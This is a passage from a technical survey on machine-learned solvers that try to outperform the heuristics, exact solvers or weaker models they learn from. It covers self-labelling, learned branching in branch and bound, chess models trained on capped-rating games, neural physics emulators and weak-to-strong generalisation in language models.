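With 10 rollouts, neither student matched the teacher. With 200, the relabelled student surpassed both KaMIS runs but took 373 seconds per graph. KaMIS gained 0.24 nodes when its time rose from 10 to 24 seconds and might well gain more in 373, so the equal-time test remains unsettled. The student fails the best-solver test because RLSA, which makes random changes to a solution and favours those that improve it, found slightly larger sets more than 500 times as fast. Zhang and Swoboda acknowledge that samplers dominate on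 these graphs, and audits of other search-heavy solvers have also found that search can contribute more than the network.

On 500-city TSP maps, self-labels were much less successful. A student trained on LKH-3's tours had a gap of 0.11%, while one trained only on its own tours had a gap of 2.26%. Both used 40 rollouts and finished with 2-opt. The second student's labels improved from about 10% longer than LKH-3's tours to less than 2% longer, but never matched them. A likely reason is that a random map almost certainly has only one optimal tour for a poorly guided search to find, while a random graph has many independent sets of the largest size.

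### Why the loop stalls

Self-labelling makes progress only while the search finds something better than the student's usual solution. Progress can stop if the student assigns too much probability to its usual choices. If a better choice has a probability of one in ten thousand, 128 samples contain it only 1.3% of the time. Training on the labels from the other 98.7% makes the usual choice even more likely. Pirnay and Grimm saw this when they restricted sampling to the most probable actions. Training went well as long as those actions covered at least 95% of the total probability, but with a threshold below 90%, the student converged too early because it only learned to amplify its own decisions. They therefore start each set of samples with the restriction and relax it from round to round.

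More samples are only a partial remedy. Corsini and colleagues found that SLIM still worked with 32 samples per instance instead of 256, though the resulting network did somewhat worse, particularly on instances larger than those in training. Memory limits kept them from going beyond 256. Improving how samples are chosen can take less computation than drawing more of them. In Pirnay and Grimm's tests on partly trained networks, guided sampling with 128 solutions reached smaller gaps than unguided sampling without repeats did with 640, both on CVRP and on a larger job-shop size.

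The loop also stalls when the search cannot make the changes that are still needed. On 10,000-city maps, SIL's successor still had a gap of about 4.5% after 100 rounds of rebuilding stretches of at most 100 cities. Raising the limit to 1,000 cities reduced the gap to 2.3%, but raising it to 10,000 gave no further improvement and took more than three times as long. The result also depends on the starting solution. On CVRP with 100,000 customers, 50 rounds of rebuilding from a random-insertion solution gave a slightly worse result than a single greedy pass by the same network.

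A subtler problem arises when labelling and solving use different searches. When TRM4CO relabelled its graphs by choosing the whole set at once, it became very good at choosing sets that way. But peeling, which commits two nodes at a time, then made its results 1 to 3 percentage points worse instead of 3 to 5 points better. Zhang and Swoboda suspect that the scores had come to indicate whether a node belonged to the model's preferred set. Peeling needs scores that indicate whether a node is safe to include in some good set. The problem disappeared when they used peeling for the relabelling too.

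Finally, the labels may leave little or no room for improvement. On graphs derived from logic problems, TRM4CO trained on labels that an exact solver had proved optimal, so relabelling could not have improved them. With ten rollouts, it matched the solver on almost every test graph. Progress can also stop when the labels are only close to optimal. A student whose tours are 0.11% too long will rarely improve on an LKH-3 tour that is 0.01% too long, so nearly all its labels stay the same. When gaps are this small, the reference tours also need checking. Zhang and Swoboda found that the tours distributed with a standard set of 500-city test maps, supposedly optimal solutions from Concorde, were on average 0.23% too long, so a student could have beaten them without beating Concorde itself.

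## Learned branching rules inside exact solvers

A network that builds its own tours or schedules may build bad ones. Some researchers avoid this risk by using the network only to make decisions inside an exact solver, which still returns an optimal solution and a proof of optimality whatever those decisions are. The student therefore cannot find better solutions than its teacher. It can only make the solver finish sooner or explore less, so the relevant test is speed.

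### Branch and bound

Many exact solvers work on mixed-integer linear programs, in which the cost and the constraints are linear and some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose a workshop rents machines by the day. Type A costs €300 and makes 4 crates of bolts and 2 of nuts. Type B costs €200 and makes 1 crate of bolts and 3 of nuts. The workshop needs 7 crates of bolts and 9 of nuts, so it must solve

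$$\min\; 300a + 200b \quad\text{subject to}\quad 4a + b \ge 7,\quad 2a + 3b \ge 9,\quad a, b \in \{0,1,2,\ldots\}.$$

If the workshop could rent fractions of a machine, this would be an ordinary linear program, which is easy to solve. The answer is $a = 1.2$ and $b = 2.2$, at a cost of €800. No whole-number solution can cost less, so €800 is a lower bound.

Branch and bound then picks a variable with a fractional value and splits the problem in two. If it branches on $a$, the results are:

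- With $a \le 1$, the best solution is $a = 1$, $b = 3$, for €900. Both values are whole, so the workshop could use this solution.
- With $a \ge 2$, the best solution is $a = 2$, $b = 1.67$, for €933. Every whole-number solution in this branch costs at least that much, so the solver discards the branch.

The €900 solution is therefore optimal, and the search tree has three nodes, including the original problem. Branching on $b$ first produces five nodes. The branch $b \ge 3$ leads to the same €900 solution, but $b \le 2$ gives $a = 1.5$ for €850, so it might still contain a solution cheaper than €900. The solver has to branch again, on $a$, to rule that out.

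On larger problems the choice of variable matters far more. Strang, Alès and colleagues (2025) report in *A Markov Decision Process for Variable Selection in Branch & Bound* that, on one set of problems, random choices led to trees of about 272,000 nodes, while a trained network's choices led to trees of 2,610 nodes.

### Strong branching

Strong branching chooses a variable by trying them all. For each variable with a fractional value, it solves the two linear programs that branching on that variable would create, and records how much each raises the lower bound. If the two increases for variable $j$ are $\Delta_j^-$ and $\Delta_j^+$, a common score is

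$$\text{score}(j) = \max(\Delta_j^-, \epsilon)\cdot\max(\Delta_j^+, \epsilon),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that breaks ties. In the workshop example, branching on $a$ raises the bound by €100 and €133, while branching on $b$ raises it by €50 and €100. The scores are about 13,300 and 5,000, so strong branching picks $a$ and gets the smaller tree.

Strong branching usually produces very small trees, but with 100 fractional variables it has to solve 200 linear programs to make one decision. Solvers therefore use it sparingly. SCIP, an open-source solver that most of these studies use, applies it early in the search and then switches to pseudocosts, estimates based on how much branching on each variable has raised the bound so far.

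### A network that copies strong branching

In *Exact Combinatorial Optimization with Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), Gasse, Chételat and colleagues trained a network to predict strong branching's choice without solving the trial programs. They represented each node of the search tree as a graph with a point for each variable and each constraint, and a line joining each variable to the constraints that contain it. The network passes information from the variables to the constraints and back once, then gives each fractional variable a probability of being chosen.

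The researchers trained by imitation alone, using a cross-entropy loss on 100,000 strong-branching decisions recorded on 10,000 random instances. They trained a separate network for each of four problems, one of which was MIS. In set covering, the solver must choose the cheapest collection of sets that together contain every item. In a combinatorial auction, it must accept the most valuable combination of bids that do not compete for the same goods. In facility location, it must decide which sites to open and which customers each one serves.

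The table gives the average node count and average solving time in seconds. The last two rows are for instances twice as large as those in training.

| Problem | Strong branching | SCIP's default rule | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set covering | 17 nodes, 17.3 s | 54 nodes, 9.0 s | 134 nodes, 6.6 s |
| Auctions | 6 nodes, 4.1 s | 10 nodes, 2.7 s | 70 nodes, 1.9 s |
| Facility location | 14 nodes, 30.4 s | 22 nodes, 26.6 s | 107 nodes, 22.1 s |
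| MIS | 7 nodes, 23.6 s | 20 nodes, 8.8 s | 43 nodes, 6.4 s |
| Set covering, larger | 171 nodes, 411 s | 1,741 nodes, 60 s | 1,450 nodes, 42 s |
| MIS, larger | 38 nodes, 1,504 s | 729 nodes, 111 s | 1,841 nodes, 193 s |

The student explored 6 to 12 times as many nodes as its teacher on instances of the training size, but finished sooner on all four problems. It beat SCIP's default rule everywhere except on the larger maximum independent set instances, where it solved 82 of 100 within the one-hour limit and the default rule solved all 100.

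### Why worse choices can save time

The student matched strong branching's top choice only 65.5% of the time on set covering and 56.5% on MIS. It could still win because its choices were cheap. If a tree has $N$ nodes, and each takes time $\ell$ for the solver's ordinary work and $d$ for choosing a variable, the total time is roughly

$$T = N(\ell + d).$$

On the smaller set-covering instances, strong branching took about 1 second per node and the student about 0.05. The student needed 8 times as many nodes but still finished in less than half the time.

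Improving the student's choices can therefore make the solver slower. Gasse and colleagues found that a larger network slightly reduced the number of nodes but increased the total time. Later researchers reduced the computation needed for each decision further. *LLM4Branch* (2026) describes a design that runs the graph network only at the top of the tree and a much smaller network everywhere else.

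Comparing tree sizes also puts the learned network at a disadvantage. Strang and colleagues point out that when SCIP uses one of its own branching rules, it also runs routines that tighten the problem, which reduces the number of nodes but takes time. Node counts are therefore fair for comparing two networks, but a fair comparison between a network and strong branching has to use solving time.

### How good a teacher is strong branching?

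*Speeding Up Mixed-Integer Programming Solvers with Sparse Learning for Branching* (2026) makes the ceiling argument for branching, that the student inherits the expert's weaknesses where the expert is suboptimal. Strong branching is not optimal, since it looks only one step ahead. To measure how far from optimal it is, Dey, Dubey and colleagues (2021), in *A Theoretical and Computational Analysis of Full Strong-Branching*, wrote a program that finds the smallest possible tree and ran it on 100 instances from each of ten problem families. The table gives the average number of nodes for four of the families.

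| Problem | Smallest possible tree | Strong branching | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lot-sizing (planning production batches) | 111.5 | 131.1 | 651.6 |
| Portfolio optimisation | 97.4 | 171.1 | 659.1 |
| Packing | 25.4 | 40.9 | 59.9 |
| Vertex cover | 7.1 | 9.1 | 12.2 |

Across the ten families, a perfect rule would have needed 15% to 43% fewer nodes than strong branching. A rule trained to imitate strong branching therefore has some room to build smaller trees, but not much. The instances had at most 20 binary variables because finding the smallest tree takes exponential time. Dey and colleagues warn that the results may not hold for larger instances.

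For vertex cover, where the task is to choose the fewest vertices that touch every edge of a graph, strong branching is provably close to the best possible rule in the worst case. If $\Gamma$ is the difference between the true optimum and the optimum of the linear programming relaxation, strong branching produces a tree with at most about $2^{2\Gamma+2}$ nodes, plus a term proportional to the size of the graph. On some graphs, every rule needs at least $2^{2\Gamma+1}-1$ nodes.

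But Dey and colleagues also constructed problems with $2n$ variables on which strong branching needs at least $2^{n+1}-1$ nodes, although a tree with at most $4n+1$ nodes exists. For $n = 20$, that is more than two million nodes against at most 81. The smaller tree branches on variables that already have integer values in the linear program's solution. A learned rule that chooses only among fractional variables, as Gasse and colleagues' network does, cannot produce that tree however it is trained.

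### Learning from the size of the tree

Reinforcement learning can train a network directly to produce small trees, but an untrained network makes poor choices that lead to enormous ones. Each training run is therefore slow, and it is hard to tell which of thousands of decisions made the tree so large.

Tree Markov decision processes, which Etheve and colleagues introduced in 2020 and Scavuzzo and colleagues developed in 2022, make this easier by judging each decision only by the part of the tree below it. *TreeDQN* (2023) uses the same framework. If $S(x)$ is the number of nodes below node $x$, then after branching

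$$S(x) = 2 + S(x_{\text{left}}) + S(x_{\text{right}}).$$

In the workshop example, branching on $a$ gives $2 + 0 + 0 = 2$, and branching on $b$ gives $2 + 2 + 0 = 4$.

This works only if the size of one branch does not depend on decisions in another. Suppose the solver has branched on $b$ and explores $b \le 2$ first. It has not yet found the €900 solution, so it cannot discard the €933 node and must split it too, which leaves four nodes below the branch instead of two. Depth-first search removes this problem by finishing one branch before starting the next. When the solver starts a branch, it already has the best solution from all the finished ones, whichever variables it branched on there. However, depth-first search can spend a long time in unpromising parts of the tree.

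*Reinforcement Learning for Branch-and-Bound Optimisation using Retrospective Trajectories* (Parsonson, Laterre and Barrett, 2022) lets the solver explore in any order. After the solver finishes, the training program cuts the tree into paths, each running down from one node to the end of a branch. The student trains on these paths, which are far shorter than the full sequence of decisions, and receives a penalty of 1 for every step that does not close the branch. On problems with 500 constraints and 1,000 variables, Parsonson and colleagues report results 3 to 5 times better than the earlier reward-driven method and within about 20% of Gasse and colleagues' imitator. On small instances, their student beat the imitator.

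Strang and colleagues dispute part of this. They found that the version of the earlier method in that comparison had also trained on retrospective paths, so it was not the original method. In their own tests, the two performed about equally well.

They returned to depth-first search and treated the whole tree as the state. This lets the student learn from several decisions at once. After $k$ decisions, $k+1$ nodes are still open, so

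$$S(x) = 2k + \sum_{i=1}^{k+1} S(x_i).$$

The tree framework instead assumes that the solver splits every node at each level, which would give eight nodes after three levels. Depth-first search never explores in that order. On set covering, learning from three decisions at a time instead of one reduced the average tree from 158.9 to 152.3 nodes. Most of the improvement over earlier methods came from having the network predict a range for the size of the tree instead of an exact number.

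### Planning with an imagined tree

*Planning in Branch-and-Bound* (Strang, Alès and colleagues, 2025) adapts MuZero, a program that learned to play board games by planning with its own model of the game. Solving real linear programs to look ahead would be too slow, so the network learns to predict, for any choice of variable, an internal description of the two new nodes, how large a tree each will need, and whether the solver can discard it immediately. During training, a search through these predicted trees finds better choices than the network's first guess, and the network learns to make them. In the main tests, the network chose variables without this search.

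The two studies by Strang and colleagues used the same test instances, so one table can compare all the methods. The table includes multiple knapsack, the problem of packing items into several knapsacks with limited capacity. Each cell gives the number of nodes and the time in seconds. REINFORCE and DQN are the two reinforcement learning algorithms used with the tree framework.

| Method | Set covering | Auctions | MIS | Multiple knapsack |
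|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong branching | 36, 12.93 s | 28, 6.21 s | 25, 45.87 s | 162, 0.69 s |
| Imitator | 134, 0.90 s | 84, 0.65 s | 40, 0.36 s | 272, 0.69 s |
| Tree framework, REINFORCE | 649, 2.32 s | 168, 0.94 s | 154, 0.92 s | 437, 1.57 s |
| Tree framework, DQN | 176, 0.83 s | 203, 1.11 s | 168, 1.00 s | 266, 0.73 s |
| Retrospective paths | 183, 1.14 s | 103, 0.78 s | 223, 1.81 s | 250, 0.67 s |
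| Whole tree as state | 152, 0.77 s | 98, 0.62 s | 103, 0.69 s | 237, 0.66 s |
| Planning | 186, 0.87 s | 85, 0.54 s | 45, 0.32 s | 220, 0.55 s |

The planning method was faster than the imitator on all four problems, but the margins were small and the confidence intervals for their overall times overlap. These times exclude the solver's preparation of each instance, which took 4.74 seconds on set covering regardless of the branching rule. With preparation included, the planning method took 5.61 seconds on set covering and the imitator took 5.64. No network built smaller trees than strong branching.

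On MIS, the planning method, which was trained on results, found good choices that strong branching would not have made. It made the same choice as strong branching 39% of the time, against 45% for the imitator, and its cross-entropy was more than twice as high. Yet when both methods used depth-first search, it needed 44.8 nodes, compared with 68.5 for the imitator.

On larger instances, the imitator was faster than the planning method on three of the four problems:

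| Method | Set covering | Auctions | MIS | Multiple knapsack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong branching | 672, 398 s | 390, 255 s | 170, 2,172 s | 1,709, 12.5 s |
| Imitator | 2,610, 23.1 s | 1,282, 9.4 s | 1,993, 38.6 s | 11,730, 43.5 s |
| Planning | 5,869, 46.2 s | 1,665, 9.1 s | 2,853, 41.1 s | 13,574, 51.2 s |

Strang and colleagues blame depth-first search, which becomes less efficient when good solutions are harder to find. Their study of the whole-tree method also suggests that a network that predicts tree sizes is at a disadvantage because it has to make predictions for trees far larger than any in its training data, while an imitator only has to pick a variable. On multiple knapsack, the teacher took less time and fewer nodes than both students, so faster decisions do not always make up for worse ones.

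### A deliberately weak teacher

Feng and Yang (2024), in *SORREL*, tested what happens when good labels are not available. Their teacher used strong branching for a random 5% of its decisions and pseudocosts for the rest. SORREL first trains on the teacher's recorded decisions by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,a^*)}\big[\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim p_\theta}Q(x,a) + \log p_\theta(a^* \mid x)\big].$$

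Here $x$ is the solver's state and $a^*$ is the variable the teacher chose. In the first term, $Q$ estimates how much a choice will raise the lower bound in the long run. The second term is ordinary imitation, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. The student then trains on new problems and imitates decisions from its own smallest trees if those decisions turned out better than expected. The table gives average solving times in seconds.

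| Problem | Strong branching | Weak teacher | Imitator of the weak teacher | SORREL | SCIP's default rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set covering | 6.06 | 2.71 | 2.05 | 1.95 | 2.09 |
| MIS | 61.49 | 15.18 | 5.51 | 4.46 | 5.59 |
| Auctions | 54.31 | 12.21 | 8.97 | 4.40 | 3.60 |
| Facility location | 96.64 | 33.60 | 30.02 | 27.81 | 29.28 |
| Multiple knapsack | 20.89 | 6.53 | 10.52 | 2.54 | 0.64 |

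SORREL was faster on all five problems than both its teacher and a model trained only to imitate that teacher. The imitation-only model also beat the teacher on four of them. Training on reward without a teacher was less reliable. For example, the method from *TreeDQN* took 2,084 seconds on auctions.

On multiple knapsack, SORREL also built much smaller trees than strong branching, with 142 nodes against 522. An imitator of strong branching needed 305 nodes, also fewer than strong branching itself, while the weak teacher needed 563 and its imitator 458. Feng and Yang explain that strong branching is a poor guide on these problems because the linear program gives little information about the true solution. But tree sizes varied enormously from run to run, and in Strang and colleagues' tests on multiple knapsack, strong branching needed fewer nodes than its imitator. On larger instances of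 the other four problems, SORREL's trees were bigger than strong branching's but smaller than those of the weak teacher's imitator. On set covering, for example, SORREL needed 485 nodes, strong branching 290 and the weak teacher's imitator 509.

Feng and Yang also varied the quality of the teacher, which few of the routing studies did. On MIS, they raised the share of the teacher's decisions made by strong branching from 5% to 10%, 20% and 50%. SORREL and the imitator both improved as the teacher did, and SORREL outperformed the imitator at every level. With the better teachers, SORREL also built smaller trees than an imitator of pure strong branching, but they were still clearly larger than those built by strong branching itself.

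*LLM4Branch* (2026) uses a language model to discover branching rules. *Sequence-Structured Decision Learning for Branch-and-Bound in Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2026) trains one network to choose both the branching variable and the next node to explore, based on the history of the search. Learning to choose the node could help with the problem that depth-first search caused for the planning method. Strang and colleagues' comparison predates these methods, so it shows that planning outperformed the reward-driven rules of 2025 but not which method performs best now.

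### Proposing solutions in Benders decomposition

A student can also take over a larger part of an exact algorithm. Benders decomposition puts a problem's yes-or-no decisions in a master problem and the rest in a subproblem. The solver fixes those decisions, solves the subproblem, and uses the result to add a constraint to the master problem. It repeats this until the upper and lower bounds meet. The master problem grows with every round, so solving it exactly each time becomes slow.

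In *Graph-Based Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Benders Decomposition*, Agyeman, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a network to propose solutions to the master problem. They first trained it to imitate a branch-and-bound solver, then rewarded it for valid proposals and short computing time. The network cannot improve on an exact solver's answer to the master problem, but the algorithm does not need the best answer in every round, especially in early rounds, when the master problem is still a rough approximation.

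A separate check accepts a proposal only if the network is confident and the solution is valid and good enough. Otherwise, the ordinary solver takes over. The method cut solving time by 42% on a small nonlinear problem, with no loss of solution quality, and by 23% on an irrigation schedule, with no loss of water efficiency. These savings were measured for the whole system, so they do not show how much the reward contributed beyond imitation.

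## Students and teachers in chess, physical simulation and language models

The routing experiments could not isolate the effect of a better teacher. Some other fields allow more control. In online chess, for example, every player has a rating, so an experimenter can leave out games by players rated above a chosen level.

### Chess players with capped ratings

Zhang and colleagues proved a theorem in which any gain over the best teacher depends on low-temperature sampling, and they tested this prediction on games from the chess site Lichess. They trained networks with 50 million parameters on games between players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500 (1500 is about average). Each network learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game, and received no ratings, rules or view of the board.

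The researchers rated each student by having it play 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, a strong chess program. A student lost if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. The sampling temperature ranged from 0.001, at which sampling is almost greedy, to 1.5.

Each chess student's cap is the highest rating among the players it learned from. At a temperature of 0.001, the students with caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of roughly 1500 without search, surpassing all their teachers. At high temperatures they did not exceed their caps. The student with a cap of 1500 only matched the players in its data.

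The gain came mostly from a small number of positions. Zhang and colleagues compared each move that the 1000-cap student made at a temperature of 0.001 with 100 moves sampled at a temperature of 1. By Stockfish's estimate, the low temperature raised the chance of winning from 37.8% to 39.95% on average, and by more than 5 percentage points in some positions. This comparison follows the performance difference lemma, with Stockfish's estimate in place of the teacher's cost-to-go.

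### Why the highest cap gave no gain

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player with scattered blunders added. Different players blunder in different positions, so the most common move is usually sound. But a 1500-rated player may not resemble a 2000-rated player with added blunders. If most 1500-rated players misjudge the same position, the most common move is wrong.

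To check this, the researchers measured how varied the moves were in positions that occurred more than 100 times in a sample of a million games. If players chose move $a$ with frequency $q(a)$ and had $A$ legal moves, the measure is

$$-\frac{\sum_a q(a)\log_2 q(a)}{\log_2 A}.$$

Move variety is 0 if everyone makes the same move and 1 if all legal moves are equally common. It fell as the cap rose, which fits the explanation. However, positions common enough to measure occur mainly in openings and endgames, so the measure misses most of the middle game. Variety also shows only that players disagreed, not that the majority was right.

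The network itself may also have limited the students' ratings, because all three ended up near 1500. Training the same network on games by much stronger players would help separate the two explanations. Maia 1, an earlier network with a different design, shows a similar gain. Zhang and colleagues note that it learned from players rated 1100 to 1200 and plays at about 1500.

The chess models learned from thousands of teachers with different weaknesses, whereas a routing dataset usually comes from one program. The chess result is therefore most relevant to heuristics whose errors vary, such as simulated annealing.

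The strongest chess networks that play without search now learn from a much better teacher. The network released by the Leela Chess Zero project learned to predict how often a tree search visited each move. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) trained it further with rewards from self-play. After about 2,000 steps, its accuracy on 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, while its playing strength stayed the same or rose slightly. In 71% of the puzzles that the original network failed, it had ranked the right move second. The extra training corrected such near misses but recovered no solution that the original network had given a probability below about 5%. This exploration problem also limits reward-driven routing solvers.

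A control version trained only on puzzles improved the most at solving them, but its rating in games fell by about 260 points. Solving puzzles is an imperfect proxy for winning games, much as matching a label is an imperfect proxy for producing a short tour.

### Removing errors, choosing sources and combining facts

Abreu and colleagues distinguish three ways a student can surpass all its teachers: removing their errors, choosing the right teacher for each question, and combining what different teachers know. They built a network of facts with the structure of a real database but with invented names, so that a pretrained language model could not already know the answers. The student learned from paragraphs that simulated experts wrote about these facts.

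The first mechanism is majority voting, which in the experiment described earlier lifted accuracy from about 20% to over 80%. For the second, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 areas and gave each expert more accurate knowledge of some areas than others. An expert with accuracy $s$ in an area wrote down a fact from that area with probability

$$\alpha s + (1-\alpha).$$

Experts write about everything equally often at $\alpha = 0$ and mostly about what they know at $\alpha = 1$. The student's accuracy was nearly perfect with enough experts and a high $\alpha$, even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts.

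Combining knowledge was much harder. Each test question linked two facts, such as who founded a city and where the founder was born, and no single expert knew both. After training on 80,000 linked facts that individual experts did know, the student answered 34% of these questions correctly, against 20% for simple guessing rules. Its accuracy rose above 60% when it wrote down the intermediate fact first, which, as Abreu and colleagues point out, turns the task into choosing the right source twice.

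The second mechanism has a direct counterpart in optimisation, where a dataset can use a different heuristic for each kind of map. The third is harder to carry over because good stretches of different tours may join up badly, whereas true facts combine into a true answer. CDQAC, the scheduling method that joined parts of different schedules, relied on recorded scores to decide which parts fit together. The taxonomy also leaves out skill discovery, Abreu and colleagues' term for acquiring skills that no teacher has even in part. Reward-driven solvers and solvers that train on their own best solutions can acquire such skills because their training uses measured results.

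### Emulators that beat their numerical solver

In physical simulation, a student can beat a deterministic teacher that makes systematic errors. The teacher is a numerical solver, which divides space into cells and time into steps, then calculates how a quantity such as heat or pressure changes from one step to the next. This approximation causes discretisation error. The student is an emulator, a network that learns to reproduce the solver's steps, usually to save time.

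Koehler and Thuerey (2025), in *Neural Emulator Superiority*, trained emulators only on the output of inaccurate solvers. They then compared both emulator and solver with a more accurate reference solution. Their measure is

$$\xi_t = \frac{\text{emulator's error after } t \text{ steps}}{\text{training solver's error after } t \text{ steps}},$$

and the emulator surpasses its teacher when $\xi_t$ is below 1.

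For example, suppose a wave moves one cell to the right at every step without changing shape. One common solver sets each cell's new value to the average of its own old value and its left neighbour's new value. This is stable but flattens the wave. The emulator is simpler. It adds a fixed multiple of the cell's old value to a fixed multiple of the left neighbour's old value.

If the emulator trains on a wave that repeats every eight cells, the multiples 0.27 and 0.46 reproduce the solver's output exactly, including its error. The table shows one step of a shorter wave, which repeats every four cells.

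| Cell | Old value | Exact new value | Solver | Emulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −0.20 | −0.46 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| 4 | −1 | 0 | −0.40 | −0.27 |

The solver's mean squared error is 0.40 and the emulator's is 0.18, so their ratio, $\xi_1$, is 0.45. The solver's error follows from its formula and grows as waves get shorter. The emulator's error depends on a simpler formula. It equals the solver's error on the training wave but grows more slowly on the shorter wave.

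Koehler and Thuerey prove, for three linear equations, that a learned emulator can be more accurate than the solver that generated its training data. For advection (transport by a steady flow) and diffusion, the emulator did better than the solver on waves shorter than those in training. For the Poisson equation, which describes, for example, the steady temperature around fixed heat sources, the training solver was an iterative method stopped early. Such methods remove long-wave errors slowly, so the emulator did better mainly on waves longer than those in training.

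Experiments with neural networks covered advection and the Burgers equation, in which smooth waves steepen into shocks. On advection, nearly all the networks were no more accurate than their training solver at first but surpassed it after several steps. According to imitation theory, a student's errors can compound, but here the solver's errors accumulated faster. When the test waves were more varied than the training waves, only a convolutional network, which calculates each value from nearby cells, kept an advantage. On the Burgers equation, the training solver stopped its calculations early and so moved shocks at the wrong speed. A network trained only on the start of each simulation, while the waves were still smooth, moved the later shocks more accurately than the solver, but only for a limited number of steps.

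Koehler and Thuerey state that the effect depends on the equation, the network and the length of the simulation, and that the training solver has to be inaccurate enough to leave room for improvement. They also cite a 2024 study by Mohan and colleagues in which networks learned the errors in their simulation data. The emulators have not passed a test comparable to the best-solver test, since the reference is itself a better solution method.

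Like most learned routing solvers, these emulators were trained from scratch. They outperformed their teacher because they used a simpler rule that happened to suit the problem better. Solvers trained on tours from farthest insertion may have outperformed it in a similar way.

In physical simulation, unlike in routing, detecting an improvement requires a reference more accurate than the training solver. If Koehler and Thuerey had used the training solver as the reference, every improvement on it would have counted as an error.

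### Language models with weaker teachers

In weak-to-strong generalisation, a large language model trains on a smaller model's labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, designed the original experiment at OpenAI as an analogy for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. It has three steps:

1. Train a small pretrained model on correct labels, then use it to label new examples.
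2. Train a large pretrained model on those labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels, for comparison.

If $P$ is performance on the task, the share of the performance gap recovered is

$$\frac{P(\text{student}) - P(\text{teacher})}{P(\text{large model with correct labels}) - P(\text{teacher})}.$$

For example, if the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the large model with correct labels 80%, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that recovers any of the gap has surpassed its teacher.

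| Task | Share of the gap recovered by plain imitation |
|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Over 20% even with very weak teachers; often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers; sometimes over 40% when teacher and student were close in size |
| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% |

Burns and colleagues also added a training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradict the labels. On the language tasks, this raised the median share of the performance gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80% for the largest student of the weakest teacher. However, this method is no longer pure imitation, and it did not help in every setting.

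Larger students copied fewer of the teacher's errors, although they had more capacity to copy them. But when the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen all the training data once. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best point would have increased the recovered share by 15 percentage points. Finding that point required correct labels, so stopping there is not a usable method.

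### When the student exceeds its teacher

One line of theory relates the student's gain to how far it disagrees with its teacher. For predictions scored by squared error, the basic result is

$$E(\text{student}) \le E(\text{teacher}) - M,$$

where $E$ is the mean squared error against the truth and $M$ is the mean squared difference between the student's and the teacher's predictions. The result requires that the student be able to represent the truth, that the average of any two available students also be available, and that the student fit the teacher as closely as it can.

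Suppose the right answer to two questions is 5, the teacher answers 4 and 8, and the student cannot tell the questions apart. The student's best fit to the teacher's answers is 6 for both. The teacher's mean squared error is $(1+9)/2 = 5$, and the mean squared difference between student and teacher is $(4+4)/2 = 4$. The student's mean squared error is only 1, because it could not represent the rest of the teacher's error.

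In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) extended this kind of guarantee to a loss based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They also found that the teacher must be reasonably accurate and that too much training on its labels can undo the gain. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025) dropped the requirement about averages of students. In their analysis, a gain is more likely when the student approximates the teacher's posterior mean, roughly an average over possible versions of the teacher. With cross-entropy, more confident student predictions can also help, which is consistent with the chess results at low temperature.

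If a student can represent its teacher exactly, enough of the teacher's labels should remove both their disagreement and the student's gain over the teacher. Burns and colleagues expected this with unlimited data, and *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports the same pattern in language models trained on 8 to 512 billion words and word fragments. Larger students surpassed smaller teachers only when the training data was limited. With enough data, the students' loss rose again until it matched the teacher's.

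Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that limited data can help a student outperform its teacher even when the two have the same capacity. Both are linear models that fit their training examples perfectly. With $m$ labels, the student can learn only about the $m$ directions that its examples span, so it cannot fully reproduce the teacher. It misses too much of what the teacher learned if $m$ is too small, and picks up too much of the teacher's noise if $m$ is too large. Depending on the noise and the structure of the data, the student may outperform the teacher for any $m$ below the number of input variables, within one range of $m$, or within two separate ranges.

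Fewer labels might therefore produce better students in routing, where a fast heuristic can supply almost unlimited labels. Vinyals and colleagues, and Ohigashi and Hamada, each trained on a million maps for every heuristic, so their results do not show whether fewer would have been better. However, the proof covers only linear models, and a routing network also needs many examples to learn how to build tours at all.

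### What the student already knows

The large models in these experiments had already been trained on vast amounts of text. Burns and colleagues argue that the labels only have to draw out skills such a student already has, rather than teach it new ones. They also warn that their experiment may be too easy, since the pretraining text contains examples of people doing the same tasks well.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) attributes the gain to complementary knowledge. A student that would score 60% by itself and a teacher that scores 70% may know different things, so training could raise the student's score to 75%.

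Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied how pretraining affects a student's ability to surpass its teacher. In their mathematical model, the right answer depends on one direction in a space with many dimensions. A randomly initialised student starts almost at right angles to that direction and learns practically nothing, even from correct labels. Pretraining can bring the student close enough that training on a weak teacher's labels moves it closer still, until the teacher's bias stops further progress. They also tested hundreds of versions of the Pythia and OLMo language models saved at different stages of pretraining. Early versions failed to surpass their teachers, and the ability appeared fairly abruptly later on. Zeinalpour and Najafi's linear models show that pretraining is not always necessary, but it seems to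 matter a great deal for language models.

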